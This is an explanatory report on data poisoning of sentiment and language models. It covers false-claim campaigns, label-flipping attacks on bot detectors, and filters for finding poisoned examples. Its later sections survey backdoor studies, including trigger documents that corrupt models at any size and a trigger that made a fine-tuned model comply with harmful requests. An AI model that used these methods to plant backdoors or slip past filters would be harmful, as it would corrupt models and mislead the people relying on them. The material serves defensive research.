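Copying is harder to trace when people put a claim into their own words. In the simulated Telegram, Antonakaki and Ioannidis let some ordinary channels see the campaign's posts. In two runs of a week each, these channels forwarded campaign posts only two to five times, but they published 46 posts of their own repeating a false claim in one run and 31 in the other. Fifteen channels did this in each run, and none did when they could not see the campaign's posts. A program that counted channels would have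 treated them as 15 extra sources. Real people may be less easily led than these simulated channels, but they also repeat claims without naming a source.

The coordination detector then wrongly flagged some of the ordinary channels that had repeated the claims. Deleting posts from real investors who believe a false rumour removes genuine sentiment. A sentiment index should probably keep such posts, but a program that trades on facts should not count them as confirmation of the rumour.

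### Poisoning the filter

Many filters are trained models, so an attacker may be able to poison them too. Price, Nõmm and Priisalu (2019), in *Analysis of the Impact of Poisoned Data within Twitter Classification Models*, tested this on detectors for three kinds of Twitter bot. They copied random accounts from the training data, switched the copies' labels between "bot" and "genuine", and added the copies to the data. Price's thesis of the same title (2019) gives the details. The copies equalled 1% to 20% of the original data, and the detectors were 93% to 98% accurate before the attack. In the worst case, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points, to roughly 75%.

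The damage was greatest for simple linear models and smallest for models that classify an account by its most similar neighbours. Price also tried making bots in the training data look more human by increasing the number of tweets they had liked. This had no significant effect on eight of the nine models.

A poisoned filter can do more harm by deleting genuine posts than by missing false ones. If a detector correctly classified 75% of both false and genuine posts, it would remove 75 false posts and 225 genuine ones from the 1,000 in the example. The contamination rate would fall to 3.6%, but three-quarters of the deleted posts would be genuine.

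Label flipping requires access to the labelling process, not just a social media account. Price suggests that an attacker could gain this access by infiltrating the group of online workers whom researchers pay to label accounts. These detectors predate language-model bots, and an attack that needs up to 20% extra data is not very efficient. The result is therefore better evidence that filters are vulnerable than of how much poison they tolerate.

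A filter can also reinforce its own mistakes, even without an attacker. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that a detector retrained on its own output may learn from genuine users it has wrongly flagged, and so suppress legitimate minority voices. Among posts about a stock, that minority could be the few investors who doubt a popular company.

### Losing access to platform data

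Outside researchers and forecasters now have less information for telling bots from people. Twitter stopped providing users' time zones in 2018 and effectively withdrew the setting for location sharing in 2019. In Price's detectors, time zone had ranked third of ten features for finding bots that imitate people, and location sharing was part of the top-ranked feature.

The larger loss came in 2023, when X ended free access to its data interface. Yang and colleagues say many research projects were cancelled or suspended as a result. Even before that, the full version of Botometer could check at most 43,200 accounts a day with one access key, because it needed each account's recent tweets and mentions. A simpler version that used only profile information could check 8.6 million a day but was less accurate. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to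 data, but Yang and colleagues were unsure in 2024 how well this would work.

Limited access to data makes detectors rely more on text, the feature that a language model can change most easily. It also means that researchers test on old bots. Katyal could not obtain the full labelled version of a 2020 dataset in time, and Trokhymovych and colleagues' main real-world test used accounts collected by 2023. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* recommends testing detectors on later data, on other platforms and against genuine users who post very often, all of which require new data.

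Platforms can still use private information about their own accounts, but a forecaster has only the data it can obtain. If a trading firm buys posts as plain text with timestamps but no account details, it can look for copies, unusual wording and sudden surges, but it can't check an account's history or tell whether fifty similar posts came from fifty people or one.

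## Finding poisoned examples in training data

Some false posts get past every filter and end up in the training data for a later model. An operator can search for them before training, or after a finished model starts to behave oddly. The operator can check each example's label and measure how a model responds to the example during training, neither of which is possible with a day's incoming posts.

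### Examples the model finds hard to fit

Loss measures how badly a model's answer matches an example's label. For a classifier it is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to that label. Suppose the training data contains "Horrible day for $GME. Still not selling." with the label "positive". If the model gives "positive" a 5% chance and "negative" a 95% chance, the loss is 3.0, whereas it would be 0.05 if the label were "negative". A loss-based filter deletes the examples with the highest loss. This relies on the poison having wrong labels and on the model having learned enough from good data to give those labels a low probability.

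In *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, Agro and Aldarmaki (2023) split the training data into parts, train a model on all but one part, and delete examples from the left-out part whose loss is above a threshold. They repeat this for each part, so the loss for an example never comes from a model that has already memorised it. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) compares two related methods on Russian text, including posts labelled by emotion. Confident Learning also uses predictions for left-out examples, while Dataset Cartography tracks how the model's predictions for each example change over several rounds of training.

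Training on part of the data and checking the loss on the rest doesn't expose a backdoor. If 50 examples with the same trigger are split evenly into five parts, each model trains on 40 of them and learns the trigger, so the ten left out look normal. If the poisoned examples have correct labels, the filter also has no wrong labels to find. Genuine sarcastic posts often have a high loss, so the filter deletes them.

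How well loss identifies wrong labels also depends on where the errors come from. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, replaced 70% of the labels in a news dataset at random. Loss still separated right labels from wrong ones with a score above 0.90, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1. It did clearly worse when simple rules had assigned the labels, such as marking a text as African news because it named an African country. A rule makes the same mistake every time, so the model learns the mistake as if it were a real pattern. Emoticon labels also come from a rule, and an attacker who always pairs one company with a smile introduces errors that are just as consistent.

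In 2023, Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and colleagues tried a loss-based filter on their poisoned instruction data and found that it gave only moderate protection and reduced accuracy. *SEEP* (2024) starts with a model's behaviour during training, which reveals only some of the backdoor examples. The method then searches for the nearest neighbours of those examples and adds them to the suspects.

### Outliers and clusters inside the model

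A neural classifier turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, before it chooses a label. The method of spectral signatures looks for outliers among these lists. The operator trains a model on the suspect data, collects the representations of all examples with one label, and finds the direction v in which they vary most. Each example then gets the score:

score = ((h − m) · v)²

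Here h is the example's representation and m is the average for its label. The operator deletes the highest scores.

This works only if the examples vary mainly by whether they are poisoned. Posts about shares also vary by length, topic and slang, and those differences can easily hide a small amount of poison. The filter also deletes some examples whether or not poison is present, which would explain the identical counts in Jhuma and Faisal's test.

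Clustering divides the representations for each label into groups and treats a small, separate group as poison. It assumes that the poisoned examples resemble each other and are fewer than the clean ones. It fails when there is too little poison to form a group, or so much that the clean examples become the small group. Genuine posts can also split in two, for example into memes and long analyses, and the operator may then delete all the analyses.

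### Words tied too closely to one label

A backdoor trigger appears almost entirely in examples with one label. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, search for such words directly, without training a model. For each word and label they calculate:

z = (q − p) / √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here, n is the number of examples that contain the word, q is the share of those examples with the label, and p is the label's share of the whole dataset. The operator lists the words with extreme scores and deletes every example that has both a listed word and the label.

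Suppose half of all posts are positive. A nonsense trigger that appears in 50 posts, all labelled positive, scores 7.1. The word "great", which appears in 1,000 posts of which 800 are positive, scores 19. For a given share of positive labels, the score grows with the square root of the number of posts containing the word. A small backdoor can therefore rank well below ordinary sentiment words, while a trigger in 13,000 posts, all labelled positive, scores 114 and is obvious.

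This method can also find triggers in correctly labelled examples. It works only if the poisoned examples share a feature that the operator counts, so He and colleagues count grammatical structures as well as words. Counting words could not have revealed the target of Wallace and colleagues' concealed attack. The method can also mistake real opinion for poison on a stock forum. If 900 of 1,000 posts about a popular company are sincerely positive, its cashtag scores 25, and the filter may delete all 900.

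### Comparison with a trusted set

An operator who has a small set of examples known to be clean can measure how far each suspect example lies from them. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each difference by how much the clean examples vary in that direction. The operator picks a cut-off that a chosen share of the clean examples, such as 5%, would exceed.

In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025) apply this to texts given to a trained model rather than to its training data. They combine the distance with a measure of how the representation changes from one layer of the network to the next. Across four kinds of trigger and four models, their detector missed 10.0% of triggered film-review sentences and wrongly rejected 6.7% of clean ones. On Yelp reviews, it missed 2.6% of triggered texts and wrongly rejected 6.3% of clean ones.

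A trusted set used to find poisoned examples has to resemble the clean part of the suspect data. In tests on images, *SAGE* (2026) wrongly removed about 200 clean images when its trusted set covered every class equally, and 1,500 to 2,200 when it did not. A trusted set of sober news headlines would probably make r/WallStreetBets slang look like poison.

People don't have to verify every trusted example. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) uses GPT-4o to label the data and treats an example as reliable if GPT-4o's label matches the recorded one. It then trains a detector of wrong labels on these examples, along with examples whose labels it has deliberately changed. This saves money, but a poisoned post would count as reliable if GPT-4o gave it the same wrong label as the attacker.

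### Four filters on the same film reviews

He et al. tested all of these approaches except the loss-based one on SST-2, a set of 67,349 phrases and sentences from film reviews. They poisoned 20% of it and gave the poisoned examples false labels. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of poisoned examples the filter missed, and the second is the share of clean examples it deleted.

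| Filter | Rare words as trigger | A fixed sentence | A sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | 66.2% / 33.4% | 64.8% / 35.1% | 59.7% / 39.7% |
| Clustering | 7.7% / 14.4% | 2.5% / 14.6% | 0.7% / 6.2% |
| Word correlation | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 24.6% | 1.2% / 26.5% |
| Trusted set | 0.2% / 16.1% | 0.1% / 19.0% | 80.9% / 45.0% |

The spectral filter did no better than deleting examples at random. With rare-word triggers, it removed 33.8% of the poison and 33.4% of the good data. The trusted set did worse than random with sentence-structure triggers, removing 19.1% of the poison and 45.0% of the good data. The word filter worked perfectly against rare-word triggers but deleted about a quarter of the good data in the other two tests, probably because those triggers involve everyday words.

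Losing a quarter of the good data left accuracy almost unchanged at around 92%, but SST-2 is large and repetitive. A model trained on a few hundred posts about a small company would lose more accuracy, particularly since the word filter deletes only examples that contain certain words and have one particular label.

A high detection rate did not always stop the attack. Clustering caught 97.5% of the poisoned examples containing the fixed sentence, but the trigger still worked every time on a model trained on the filtered data. The 2.5% that clustering missed is about 340 examples, though the number left in that model's training data may differ because He and colleagues made every filter delete the same number of examples before training. Their own filter, which combines words and sentence structures, cut the attack success rate for the fixed sentence to 3.4%. The rate for a model trained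 on clean data was 2.9%, because it makes some of the same mistakes without poisoning. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the rates were 29.7% with their filter and 16.9% for the clean model.

Poisoning a fifth of the data is also unusually clumsy. When He and colleagues lowered the rate to 1% and used sentence structure as the trigger, the word filter missed 17.1% of the poison and deleted 18.7% of the good data. The attack still succeeded 38% of the time, compared with about 76% without a filter. They tested the other filters at low rates only on question-and-answer pairs. Clustering missed 99% of the poison at a rate of 1% and all of it at 5%, and the trusted-set filter missed more than 70% at both rates. Wallace and colleagues' open attack needed to poison only 0.07% of the data.

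### Newer filters for language models

Recent methods examine how each example would change the model. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, calculate the change that each example would make to a language model's output layer and break it down into its 16 strongest directions. They found that ordinary examples mostly push in a few directions, while backdoor examples push in many, perhaps because they have to teach the trigger as well as the normal task. If s is the share of the total push that goes in one direction, the score is:

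score = −Σ s ln(s) / ln(16)

Each example's score is 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all 16 directions are equal. The program looks for two peaks in the distribution of scores and sets its threshold at the low point between them. Because it scores each example separately, it doesn't depend on the poisoned examples forming a group.

Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on question answering with 10% of the data poisoned. GradSentry caught all the poison in every test. On one dataset with rare words as the trigger, it also deleted about 9% of the good data, judging by its reported scores. An older method that clusters representations caught all the poison but deleted about 20% of the good data. Another method, which clusters the changes themselves, deleted almost no good data but missed 11.5% of the poison. All three methods cut the attack success rate from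 85% to zero, so the missed poison did no harm here, unlike in the film reviews.

The poison in these tests made the model tell users to click a malicious link, which is much stranger than calling a negative post positive. Nobody has shown that the method works as well on sentiment labels. Checking Wagner and Metzler's 4.16 million filtered posts would take one to two and a half days at 20 to 50 milliseconds per example.

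Influence methods estimate how much each training example changes the model's errors on a trusted set. They are based on the assumption that poison must have an unusually large effect to succeed. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) gave some documents in the training data of summarisation models summaries with the opposite sentiment, then used an influence method to look for them. The most influential 20% of examples contained 87% to 89% of the poison, while the top 10% contained only 71% to 73%. Within the top 20%, they flagged the examples whose summary contradicted the document's sentiment.

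The ranking can be much less accurate. *f-INE* (2025) tested it on instructions that taught a model to write negatively about Joe Biden. Deleting the top-ranked 20% of the data would have removed just over 60% of the poisoned examples, compared with 44% for an earlier method and 20% for a random choice.

### Training that limits the effect of wrong labels

An operator can also train the model so that wrong labels affect it less, without having to find them. One approach adds a layer that converts the model's estimate of the true label into an estimate of the recorded one. If 20% of labels are wrong, a post with a 90% chance of being positive has a 74% chance of carrying a positive label (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Training compares the 74% with the recorded labels, so the classifier underneath is less likely to learn the errors. The operator removes the layer after training.

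In *An Effective Label Noise Model for DNN Text Classification*, Jindal, Pressel and colleagues (2019) tested a learned version of this layer on SST-2, using a type of neural network older than BERT. With 40% of the labels wrong, the layer raised accuracy from 64.0% to 77.4%. With half of them wrong, accuracy stayed at chance because the labels no longer contained any information.

Other methods include co-teaching, in which two models train side by side and each selects low-loss examples for the other, and label smoothing, which trains the model to assign slightly less than full probability to each example's label. In *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Wang and colleagues limit how far any single example can change the model, which greatly weakened backdoor attacks but slightly reduced accuracy. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label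 Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains a classifier against a program that keeps flipping the labels.

These methods improve BERT only slightly. Zhu and colleagues tested two versions of the temporary layer, as well as co-teaching and label smoothing. The best of them improved accuracy by less than 4 percentage points with random errors and less than 1.5 with rule-based ones, and no method was consistently the best. The gains were this small even though the researchers helped some of the methods by supplying the exact number of wrong labels.

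BERT learns a good deal about language in pretraining, before it is trained on any labels. When it is then trained on labelled examples, it learns the correct pattern first and memorises the errors later, so stopping early achieves most of what methods designed to handle wrong labels offer. With 70% of the labels in a news dataset replaced at random, accuracy fell by only about 10%. Errors that follow a rule do far more damage, and these methods are no better than BERT alone at separating them from real patterns.

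Agro and Aldarmaki found somewhat larger gains on the same two rule-labelled datasets, which contain news in Hausa and Yorùbá. Half the Hausa labels were wrong, and a model trained on them was 47.0% accurate, compared with 82.7% for one trained on correct labels. The best method, which trains two classifiers and relies on the examples they agree about, raised accuracy to 49.3%. In Yorùbá, it raised accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%, compared with 76.2% for a model trained on correct labels.

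They also list loss-based cleaning among the methods that helped, but it raised accuracy by only 0.2 points in Hausa and lowered it by 2.6 points in Yorùbá. Their thresholds may partly explain this. They considered values between 6 and 8, and with the usual formula, a loss of 6 means the model gave the recorded label a 0.25% chance. No method they tried produced a significant gain on two English datasets with errors based on disagreements between annotators.

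None of these tests of BERT involved an attacker. An attacker's wrong labels would probably be consistent, so the results for rule-based errors are a better guide to poisoning than the other results, and they are less encouraging.

### Models that track individual annotators

If the data records who assigned each label, a model can learn each person's habits. Ferdinan and Kocoń tested this in *Personalized Models Resistant to Malicious Attacks for Human-centered Trusted AI*, using Reddit comments that 82 annotators had labelled by emotion. In their simulation, malicious annotators marked a comment as negative when it contained one of 15 common words, such as "guy" or "government". They compared a model given only the text with one also given an identifier for the annotator, and measured how much of the variation in honest annotators' labels each model could explain.

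In one experiment, half the annotators were malicious but didn't falsify every label. As their chance of falsifying a given label rose from zero to 50%, the ordinary model's score fell from 24.9% to 13.6%, while the score of the model with identifiers fell only from 28.2% to 26.7%.

In the other experiment, the malicious annotators falsified every comment that contained one of the words. Tracking annotators made no significant difference until the malicious ones made up 40% of the group. At 50%, only a more complex model, which also learned a fixed bias for each word, kept a significant advantage. An operator who pays annotators should notice well before a third of them are dishonest, so tracking helps mainly in extreme cases.

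The method also predicts what a particular person would say about a post. To build a sentiment index, an operator would have to choose whose judgement to predict, and so would already need to know some honest annotators. When the labels come from emoticons, each poster is in effect the annotator. Most accounts post too little for a model to learn their habits, and an attacker can open new ones.

### What to do after finding poison

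The quickest remedy is to go back to an earlier model. This requires dated copies of the model and some idea of when the poisoned posts entered the training data. The earlier model won't have been trained on recent slang, and going back doesn't help if the contamination is older than the oldest copy. Developers also have to remove the poisoned posts from the stored data, or the next retraining will bring the problem back.

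Retraining without the suspect examples is more thorough, but it removes the influence of only the examples that the search found. He and colleagues warn that clean training data is not enough if somebody else has already poisoned the base model. The operator also has to relabel any old posts whose training labels came from the poisoned model's scores. Any forecasting model fitted to the poisoned scorer's index needs refitting on a corrected one.

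Unlearning tries to remove the effect of known poison without retraining from the beginning. Thota and Nilizadeh reverse the usual training step on the flagged examples, so that the loss on them rises:

new parameters = old parameters + α × gradient of the loss

α is small so that the model doesn't also lose useful knowledge, and the program goes back a step if the quality of summaries falls below 95% of its original level. On average, this method removed the poisoned behaviour in 85.3% of cases, using between a sixth and a quarter of the resources needed for full retraining. When attackers adapted to the defence, for example by using poison with less influence, it worked in 78% to 82% of cases.

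Hu and colleagues remove backdoors by training a copy of the model to label flagged texts differently from the original while still labelling clean texts correctly. On SST-2, this brought the attack success rate below 6% for every trigger and model they tried. Accuracy on clean texts was usually around 90%, but 83.5% in one test. When the attacker had made the poisoned examples resemble clean ones in the model's internal representations, one of the attacks on BERT still succeeded 12% of the time.

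A classifier the size of BERT takes little compute to retrain, so an operator has little reason to accept an incomplete repair through unlearning. Unlearning makes more sense for a large language model, or as a stopgap during retraining.

### Slow contamination in retrained models

An attacker can imitate the changes in language and opinion that make regular retraining necessary. Suppose a new phrase appears in 20 posts a month, all labelled positive. He and colleagues' formula gives it an unremarkable score of 4.5 for any one month, but a score of 15.5 for a year's 240 posts. Searching all the stored data therefore works better than checking each month's posts separately. But new slang that investors sincerely use when they are optimistic would get the same score.

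Comparing each model only with the previous one can miss gradual poisoning. If an operator rejects any new model that moves a company's average sentiment score by more than 0.05, an attacker who moves it by 0.03 a month stays under the limit each time and shifts the score by 0.36 in a year. Comparing each new model with a fixed one from the start of the year would catch the attack in the second month, but it would also reject models that reflect a real change in investors' opinions.

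Trusted sets also go out of date, which makes new slang look suspicious, but a replacement drawn from recent posts may already contain poison. *TraceGuard* (2026) shows that a filter can wrongly remove a lot of unfamiliar data. On image captions with no poison, the filter removed 5% to 10% of each collection when each was filtered separately, but 20% of a mixture of them, including 41% of one source and 6% of another. A filter could make the same kind of mistake with a few months of new slang among years of older posts.

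Human checks help most when the contamination is heavy. If 1% of new posts are poisoned, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Wallace and colleagues had only 50 poisoned examples among 67,439, so the same chance would require a sample of about 4,000. The reader would still have to recognise that the poisoned example was more than an ordinary labelling error.

As with sudden surges, an operator can check whether a new phrase comes from many established accounts or a small group. The operator can also wait before adding posts to the training data, then leave out any from accounts the platform has since removed. Waiting five weeks would have excluded about half of the fake accounts in Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues' test, but the model would always be five weeks behind on slang.

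## How much contamination models tolerate

Some contamination survives all filters and searches of the training data, so operators need to know how much a model can tolerate. In published results, some models still work with 70% of their training labels wrong, while contaminating less than 0.0002% of the training text can corrupt others. The results vary this widely because researchers count different things as failure. Some measure a general loss of accuracy, others a wrong answer about one target, and others a planted behaviour that a trigger activates.

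### Random errors and the one-half limit

Suppose careful readers would call a share p of the posts with a certain wording positive. If p is above one half, a classifier with two labels does best by labelling every such post positive. Now someone flips each training label with probability r, regardless of what the post says. The share of these posts with a positive label becomes (1 − r)p + r(1 − p), and its distance from one half is:

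(1 − r)p + r(1 − p) − 1/2 = (1 − 2r)(p − 1/2)

When r is below one half, 1 − 2r is positive, so the majority label and the best rule stay the same. At one half, the labels are unrelated to the text. Above one half, the rule that best fits the labels is the reverse of the correct one.

Label errors make the majority sentiment harder to detect, but a large dataset can tolerate error rates that would make a small one unreliable. If 80% of the posts are really positive, flipping 30% of the labels leaves 62% labeled positive, and flipping 40% leaves 56%. To be fairly sure that most posts are positive, by a margin of two standard errors, a program needs about 7 posts if the labels are correct, 65 if 30% are flipped, and 270 if 40% are flipped.

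The limit also depends on the number of possible labels. With k labels and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the right label stays the most common until the error rate reaches (k − 1)/k, which is 50% for two labels and 75% for four. At a 70% error rate with four labels, 30% of examples have the right label and about 23% have each wrong one, so the right label is still the most common. With only two labels, the same error rate would make the wrong label more common, and a classifier would learn to swap the two.

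It takes fewer label errors to do damage when they all go in one direction. Suppose an attacker flips 40% of the positive labels and none of the negative ones. In a group of similar posts that were 80% positive, the share labeled positive falls to 48%, so the best prediction for that group changes from positive to negative. If half of all posts were originally labeled positive, the attacker has to flip 20% of all labels.

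### Errors concentrated on one brand

An attacker who targets only one brand needs far fewer flips. Suppose a training set has 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 mention the brand, 800 labeled positive and 200 negative. Flipping 301 of the positive labels leaves 499 positive and 501 negative, so most of the brand's posts are now labeled negative. Those flips change about 30% of the brand's labels but only 0.3% of the labels in the dataset. Random flips at a rate of 0.3% would change about three of the brand's labels.

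A real classifier learns from the other words as well as the brand name, so it doesn't always follow the majority for that name. The 301 flips may therefore be too few or more than necessary. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, 50 added examples among 67,439 were enough to make a classifier label every negative test sentence about a chosen film as positive.

### Measured label-noise curves

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning with Noisy Labels for Sentence-level Sentiment Classification*, flipped random labels in three sets of review sentences, about films, laptops and restaurants. They trained a type of neural network older than BERT on each set. As the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 50%, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 50%. Any network would do that badly at the 50% mark, because labels with half their values flipped at random carry no information about sentiment.

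Newer models lose less accuracy as the share of flipped labels approaches one half. Zhu and colleagues flipped labels in the IMDB film reviews and trained BERT on them. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) did the same with Yelp reviews and three older language models. Each dataset has two labels. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled reviews.

| Model and reviews | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% | 40% | 45% |
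|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB, training stopped early | 94.0% | 92.1% | – | 85.9% | 80.1% |
| BERT, IMDB, training run to the end | 94.0% | 86.3% | – | 65.1% | 59.0% |
| GPT-2, Yelp | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% | – |
| Qwen2-0.5B, Yelp | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% | – |
| Llama-2-7B, Yelp | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% | – |

The length of training mattered as much as the share of wrong labels. BERT did about as well with 40% of labels flipped when training stopped early as it did with 20% flipped and full training. Zhu and colleagues chose the stopping point with a validation set that contained the same errors, so an operator doesn't need clean labels to decide when to stop.

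The classifiers in the two BERT rows would produce very different values for a sentiment index, calculated here as the share of positive posts minus the share of negative ones. If each classifier mislabels positive and negative posts at the same rate, a true value of +0.10 would be measured as about +0.07 with 40% of labels flipped and training stopped early, and about +0.03 without early stopping. A trading program that buys when the index is above +0.05 would buy only in the first case.

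The Yelp results are less regular. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of its labels flipped than with none, which suggests that single results can be off by several points. Qwen2 collapsed with fewer labels flipped than GPT-2 did, although it is larger and newer, so the tolerance measured on one model is a poor guide to another's.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* also includes a test in which the labels were correct but up to 40% of the training reviews contained typing or grammatical errors. These errors changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so sloppy spelling on social media is probably a minor problem compared with wrong labels.

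### Errors that follow a pattern

BERT's performance fell by only about 10% on a four-topic news dataset when 70% of the labels were wrong at random. This is impressive but explainable, because with four topics the correct label remains the most common until 75% of the labels are wrong. The result does not apply to posts labeled only positive or negative, where 70% wrong labels would teach the classifier to reverse the two.

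BERT lost far more accuracy when simple rules had assigned the labels. On the Hausa news dataset, where about half the labels were wrong, its accuracy fell to 47.0%. The dataset has five topics, so random errors at that rate would have been well below the limit of 80%. But the rules' errors were concentrated in particular topics, which an average error rate doesn't show. For example, the rules often labelled political news "Nigeria", and political news had more wrong labels than right ones.

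The comparison overstates the difference between random and rule-based errors, because the four-topic set has 108,000 training articles and the Hausa set has only 2,045 headlines. Random errors would also have lowered accuracy more on a small dataset. Agro and Aldarmaki report the same accuracy and margin of error as Zhu and colleagues for BERT on the wrong Hausa labels, so they probably reused that result rather than measuring the fall again.

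A fairer test keeps the data fixed and changes only the errors. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a model called Laya to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. Language models wrote and labelled all 2,818 training messages. Laya was 86.9% accurate when trained on the original labels.

Changing 10% of the labels at random had no detectable effect on accuracy, although a drop of up to 1.7 percentage points remains possible. Changing 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and changing 40% lowered it by 8.7. Khan and Misri then replaced 20% of the labels with the wrong label that the model most easily confused with the right one. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as with random errors at the same rate. This left Laya about as accurate as it had been with correct labels on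 only a fifth of the messages.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and the researchers picked the confusable options using the test messages, which may exaggerate the damage. They also didn't try sending all the errors to one randomly chosen option, so the extra loss could come from the errors being consistent, from the options being similar, or from both.

Language models that label data seem to make some of the more harmful errors, in which they confuse similar labels. A second model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels, and in 16 of its 33 disagreements over named options, it picked the confusable alternative. Similarly, when Wagner and Metzler had GPT-5.1 label the same Reddit posts again, most changes were between neutral and one of the other labels. An operator who uses such an error rate to estimate the loss from a curve for random flips will underestimate the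 damage.

### Does halving the contamination halve the damage?

An operator deciding whether to pay for one more round of filtering needs to know how the damage changes with the contamination rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this for language models that they trained from scratch. They corrupted a share ε of the training text and compared each model with a twin trained on clean text. Their measure was the relative rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next piece of text. Tested on clean text, the rise Δ was roughly:

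Δ ≈ C εᵃ

C is a constant, and the exponent a determines how much the damage falls when contamination is reduced. The simplest theory gives a = 2. Training on clean data brings a model to the minimum of a smooth error curve. A little contamination moves it away from the minimum by a distance proportional to ε, and near the minimum the error rises with the square of that distance. Cutting the contamination to a quarter would then cut the damage to a sixteenth.

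The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues explain this with a simplified regression problem in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. The training method caps each example's influence. A higher cap keeps more of the information but gives the poison more influence, and the best compromise depends on ε.

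If q describes how quickly extreme examples become rare, so that the chance of exceeding a size t is t to the power −q, the exponent is:

a = q / (q + 2) when data is scarce for the size of the model

a = 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful

For q = 2, these exponents are 1/2 and 1, so cutting the contamination to a quarter would halve the damage in the first case and cut it to a quarter in the second. When data is scarce, a single poisoned example can dominate whatever part of the model it affects, because there are few clean examples to outweigh it. With plentiful data, every part of the model is trained on some poison and much more clean text.

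These formulas are exact only for the simplified problem, and applying them to language models requires further assumptions that nobody has confirmed. They also describe a general loss of quality, but a backdoor can leave perplexity on clean text unchanged.

### The fewest flips that change one prediction

The natural measure of a model's tolerance on a chosen post is the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change to make the model misclassify it. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied this measure for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of a text. They assume that the attacker knows the type of classifier but not how the victim trains it.

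They proved that finding the exact number is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large dataset. They therefore calculated a lower and an upper limit. For the lower limit, they split the training data into small parts, solved each part exactly and added up the results. The total can't exceed the true number, because a classifier that gives the desired label after a set of flips must also fit the flips within every part. For the upper limit, they added thousands of copies of the chosen text with the attacker's label, trained a classifier, and counted how many of the original labels it contradicted.

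In a dataset of 1,404 handwritten digits, changing two labels was enough to make a linear classifier misclassify a particular 0 as a 4.

The limits for tweets are too far apart to be of much use. With word-based features, they averaged about 8 and 4,256 flips for a training set of 18,000 tweets. With features from BERT, the lower limit was below one. Part of the gap comes from the definition, which requires the final classifier to agree with every label after the flips. Each tweet that the classifier would have got wrong anyway therefore counts as a flip the attacker has to make.

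An earlier method that uses knowledge of the victim's classifier found an average of 216 flips, or 1.2% of the tweets, but in Gupta and colleagues' test those flips produced the desired label only 54% of the time. The number of flips needed to change the label of a typical tweet therefore remains unclear, though it will be much lower for a post the classifier was already unsure about.

### Backdoors that depend on a count

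For backdoors, a percentage can be misleading even as a rough guide. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. As is usual, the larger models got more training text, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The researchers hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the text and trained each version three times.

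Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A fixed percentage limit on poisoned data would therefore have allowed over 20 times as many poisoned documents for the largest model as for the smallest, although the largest model was no harder to corrupt.

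The number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor in fine-tuning. When Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

The figure of 250 comes from an attack that made models produce gibberish, and it may not carry over to biased sentiment. The attack's trigger never appears in ordinary text, so no clean data counteracts the poisoned examples. A company's name also appears in genuine posts, which can counteract false ones. In the earlier word-weight example, fifty false posts greatly changed the odds of a positive label for a little-known company but hardly affected a famous one. Souly and colleagues' attack is more like a backdoor that makes a model praise a company whenever an invented phrase appears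 than like a general bias in the company's favour.

The documents were also long, averaging 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain far more text than 250 social media posts. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, in which a trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

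### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can even make a backdoor work when it would otherwise have failed. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers. Every request mentioned a user called Michael. The answers contained only numbers, so no example included a German word. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these examples and asked it ordinary questions that mentioned Michael. The fresh copy never answered in German.

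Next, they mixed the same 5,000 examples with 100,000 number lists that the normal model had written for other users. The model trained on this mixture answered in German for 72.0% of the questions that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. More training steps don't explain the change, because training on the poisoned examples alone for just as long produced no German. Using 20 times as many poisoned examples produced German in at most 4% of answers.

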